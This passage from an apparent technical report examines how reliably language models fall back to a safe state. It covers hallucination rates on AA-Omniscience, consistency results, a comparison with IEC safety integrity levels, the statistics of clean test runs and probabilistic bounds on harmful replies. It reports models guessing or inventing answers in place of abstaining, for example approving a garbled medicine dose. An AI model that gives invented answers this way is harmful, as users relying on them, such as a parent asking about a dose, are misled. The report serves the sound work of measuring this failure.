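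The spread probably reflects developers' choices as well as differences in knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose slightly, so the earlier model's extra guessing was not necessary for its accuracy. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Carbon was 10 percentage points more accurate than Argon, but its rate was also higher. These figures don't show which part of the training caused the differences.

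The scoring may influence those choices. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a guess raises the expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. This is stricter than an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, but a chatbot that answers dosage questions might need to be 90% confident before answering. In its overall ranking, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of a low hallucination rate.

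The rate also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon's rate as 15% on an earlier version of the questions, compared with 4% on version 1.1. The company had removed questions that had become too easy, but that alone shouldn't change the rate much, because the rate excludes questions answered correctly. Another change, in the questions, the grading or the model, probably explains most of the drop. A model's rate of guessing on one set of questions may therefore not predict even the order of magnitude of its rate on another.

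### Right once and right every time

A safe state has to work every time, so an average over single attempts can be misleading. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Four independent attempts that each have a 97% chance of success will all succeed 89% of the time. Much of the drop could therefore come from occasional errors adding up, even if no particular wordings give the models trouble.

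These prompts have simple answers, so the exam tests normal operation and provides little direct evidence about fallbacks. Its results do suggest how a model could fail to fall back when it should. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. A model that misreads the label on a pill bottle may find nothing to doubt in its later reasoning, and so have no reason to ask for the medicine's name.

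A model that answers easy questions consistently may still guess on hard ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model. The same model guessed on 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions that it didn't answer correctly.

### Comparison with safety integrity levels

For safety functions that seldom have to act, the IEC's four safety integrity levels (SILs) correspond to bands of failure probability per demand.

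| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand |
|---|---|
| **SIL 1** | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| **SIL 2** | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| **SIL 3** | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| **SIL 4** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers choose the level by comparing the risk without the safety function with the risk they can tolerate. Suppose a chatbot receives 500 garbled dosage questions a month and, without a fallback, would invent an answer to each. If its developers decide that ten invented answers a month are tolerable, the fallback has to reduce the risk by a factor of 50, so it can fail on at most 2% of demands, which is in the band for SIL 1.

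Measured failure rates for language models are mostly worse than the lowest band. Counting every question a model can't answer correctly as a demand, Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 50% of demands and GPT-6.2 Astra on 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly missed the band at 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon was inside it at 4%. Results for smaller research models are similar. The Commit-Abstain Circuit study found that models favoured an answer on 27% of unanswerable questions, and GracefulRL's most cautious model gave wrong answers to up to 11% of the contest problems it didn't solve.

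This comparison is only an illustration, and Argon does not have a SIL 1 fallback. The levels concern physical harm, and they also set requirements for how engineers specify, design, check and document a system. A low failure rate in one test can't replace that work. The bands don't count false alarms, so a model that declined every question would have a failure rate of zero.

Chatbots are also used much more often than a typical emergency valve. For functions in continuous demand, the IEC limits dangerous failures per hour, and even SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. If a chatbot receives one confusing message per 100 hours of use and its fallback fails on 4% of them, it fails on average once every 2,500 hours, a rate 40 times the SIL 1 limit.

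### What 300 clean tests can support

If a fallback passes 300 independent tests without a failure, that is good evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. With a failure probability of $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, that chance is only 4.9%.

More generally, the 95% upper bound after $n$ tests without a failure is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

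The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. About 30 clean tests support a failure rate below 10%, the upper limit of SIL 1. The upper limits of the next three levels require about 300, 3,000 and 30,000 clean tests. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the developers would need about 475 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 1%.

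The tests have to be independent. Thirty garbled dosage questions in ten wordings each are not 300 independent tests, because a model that misreads one wording of a question may misread the other nine. Developers also can't fix the failures they find, rerun the same tests and treat the clean result as new evidence. They need new tests after each fix and after any other change to the model or the speech recogniser.

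The grading has to be accurate too. A judge with a 12% error rate would be useless here, because it would report about 36 failures in 300 perfect responses and might miss some real failures. People can read 300 responses in a day or two, but reading 30,000 would be a large project.

The hardest condition is that the tests have to resemble real demands in the right proportions. Suppose developers foresee the kinds of confusing message that make up 95% of real demands, and the fallback fails on only 0.1% of those. The other 5% are kinds that nobody thought of, and it fails on 60% of them. Tests of the foreseen kinds will produce a clean run of 300 about 74% of the time, and the developers will report a failure rate below 1%. In actual use the rate is

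$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 60\% \approx 3.1\%$$

Nearly all the failures come from kinds of messages that the tests left out. Running 30,000 tests of the same kinds would make the reported bound much tighter but would not reveal these failures.

The assumed difference between foreseen and unforeseen messages is large, but Feng and colleagues found a similarly large one when they tested their safety classifier on kinds of harm missing from its training data.

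Sampling from real conversations helps because unforeseen messages appear in the sample about as often as they do in use. But someone has to recognise them, and a misheard weight looks normal in a log. Logs also contain only past traffic, so they can't include the transcripts that a future faulty software update will produce.

### Mathematical bounds for one prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They treat all possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and multiply the token probabilities along a path to get the probability of the resulting text.

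For the father's garbled question, developers could define any reply that approves a dose as harmful. Suppose the model begins its reply with "Yes" 2% of the time, follows that with "give" half the time and then writes "her 5 ml" 40% of the time. This path has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4%, so the total probability of a harmful reply is at least that high. Finding more harmful paths raises this lower bound.

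The tree is too large to search completely, so the algorithm uses the model's activations to look for branches that seem likely to become harmful. If this guidance is poor, the search finds fewer harmful paths and the lower bound is less informative. The bound still can't exceed the true probability, as long as the program that labels replies as harmful is correct.

The team tested three fairly small models on requests for dangerous or criminal information. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, but the tree search often found some and calculated their probabilities. The largest published lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply is about one in 750,000. For the same prompt and settings, sampling gave an upper bound of 10%, so the true probability could be almost anywhere in between.

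A lower bound on the failure rate can prove that a fallback sometimes fails, and it gives developers an example to fix. To show that failures are rare enough, they need an upper bound, which Nazeri and colleagues still get from sampling.

When the fallback is a short fixed sentence, developers can easily calculate an upper bound on the probability of any other reply. They multiply the probabilities the model gives to each of the sentence's few tokens. If the exact reply "I didn't catch the amount" has a probability of 99.5% for a particular prompt, all other replies together have a probability of 0.5%. This doesn't work well for a free-form clarifying question, which has too many acceptable wordings.

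Both kinds of bound cover only the exact prompt the developers examined, including the earlier conversation. Another garbled message, or the same one after a different greeting, needs a new calculation. Nazeri and colleagues leave whole distributions of prompts to future work, and someone would still have to specify the distribution. Developers could make the input predictable by having software replace every unreadable message with one standard text and remove the conversation history, but software that can recognise an unreadable message can also send the fixed reply without involving the model.

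### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the benchmarks in this section tests the whole sequence that a safe state requires. AbstentionBench and AA-Omniscience use intact text, so they do not measure how models respond when a speech recogniser drops a number or invents a sentence. Testers could measure this with the same kind of deliberately garbled messages that developers could use for training.

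Testers would have to check separately whether a system stays in the fallback, by continuing the conversation with demands like the father's for a yes or no, changes of subject and claims that the matter is settled. Small failure rates accumulate over such a conversation. If a system has to enter the fallback, hold it at each of four later messages and then leave it, and has a 98% chance of getting each step right, it gets through all six steps only 89% of the time.

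Testers need to measure recovery separately because a model can leave the fallback too early or stay in it after the father has typed and confirmed the correct dose. They would also have to check that the model uses the corrected amount and not the garbled one from earlier in the conversation. A single-question benchmark can't detect these errors.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked for false alarms by measuring precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, but concentrated on recall because precision was generally high. Their benchmark contains many unanswerable questions, however, and precision would be much lower in ordinary use if such questions were rare there.

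Testers also need separate false-alarm rates for groups such as Swahili speakers, because an overall rate can hide a higher rate in one group. To support a rate below 1% for Swahili speakers, testers would need about 300 clear Swahili messages with no false alarms. They would need the same result for every other group they want to check.
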